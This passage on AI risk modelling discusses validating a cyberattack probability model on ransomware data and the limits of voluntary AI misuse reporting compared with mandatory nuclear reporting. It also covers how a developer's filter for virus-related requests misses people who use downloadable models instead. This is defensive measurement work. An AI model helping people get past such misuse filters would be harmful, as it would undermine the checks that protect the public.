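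A modeller could first test the method on common attacks, where the final outcome is observable. In SaferAI's small-business model without AI, an attacker who has gained administrator rights has about a 30% chance of completing the remaining steps. If responders recorded 500 intruders who got that far, whether or not defenders later stopped them, the model would predict about 152 completed attacks. A count of 250 would show that the model's probabilities for the remaining steps were too low. Accurate forecasts for ransomware would give more reason to trust the same calculation for attacks on power stations, although the later steps and the attackers would differ.

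Several features of nuclear power would be hard to reproduce for AI. US plants must report unusual events by law, in a standard format, and inspectors stationed at each plant would notice an omission. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. Reports of AI misuse come mostly from companies that choose to publish them. Attackers, unlike failed pumps, can also respond to an investigation, and one who fails at one step may try again by another route, so the fraction that each near miss contributes could be too low.

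The precursors that defenders catch may also differ from the ones they miss. If an AI developer blocks 20 people who are seeking help with a dangerous virus, the modeller has to estimate how many others used a downloadable model that leaves no record. If the number blocked rises from 20 to 40, attempts may have doubled or the filter may have improved. To tell these apart, the developer could run each new filter on a fixed sample of past conversations and report how many more cases it finds than the previous one.
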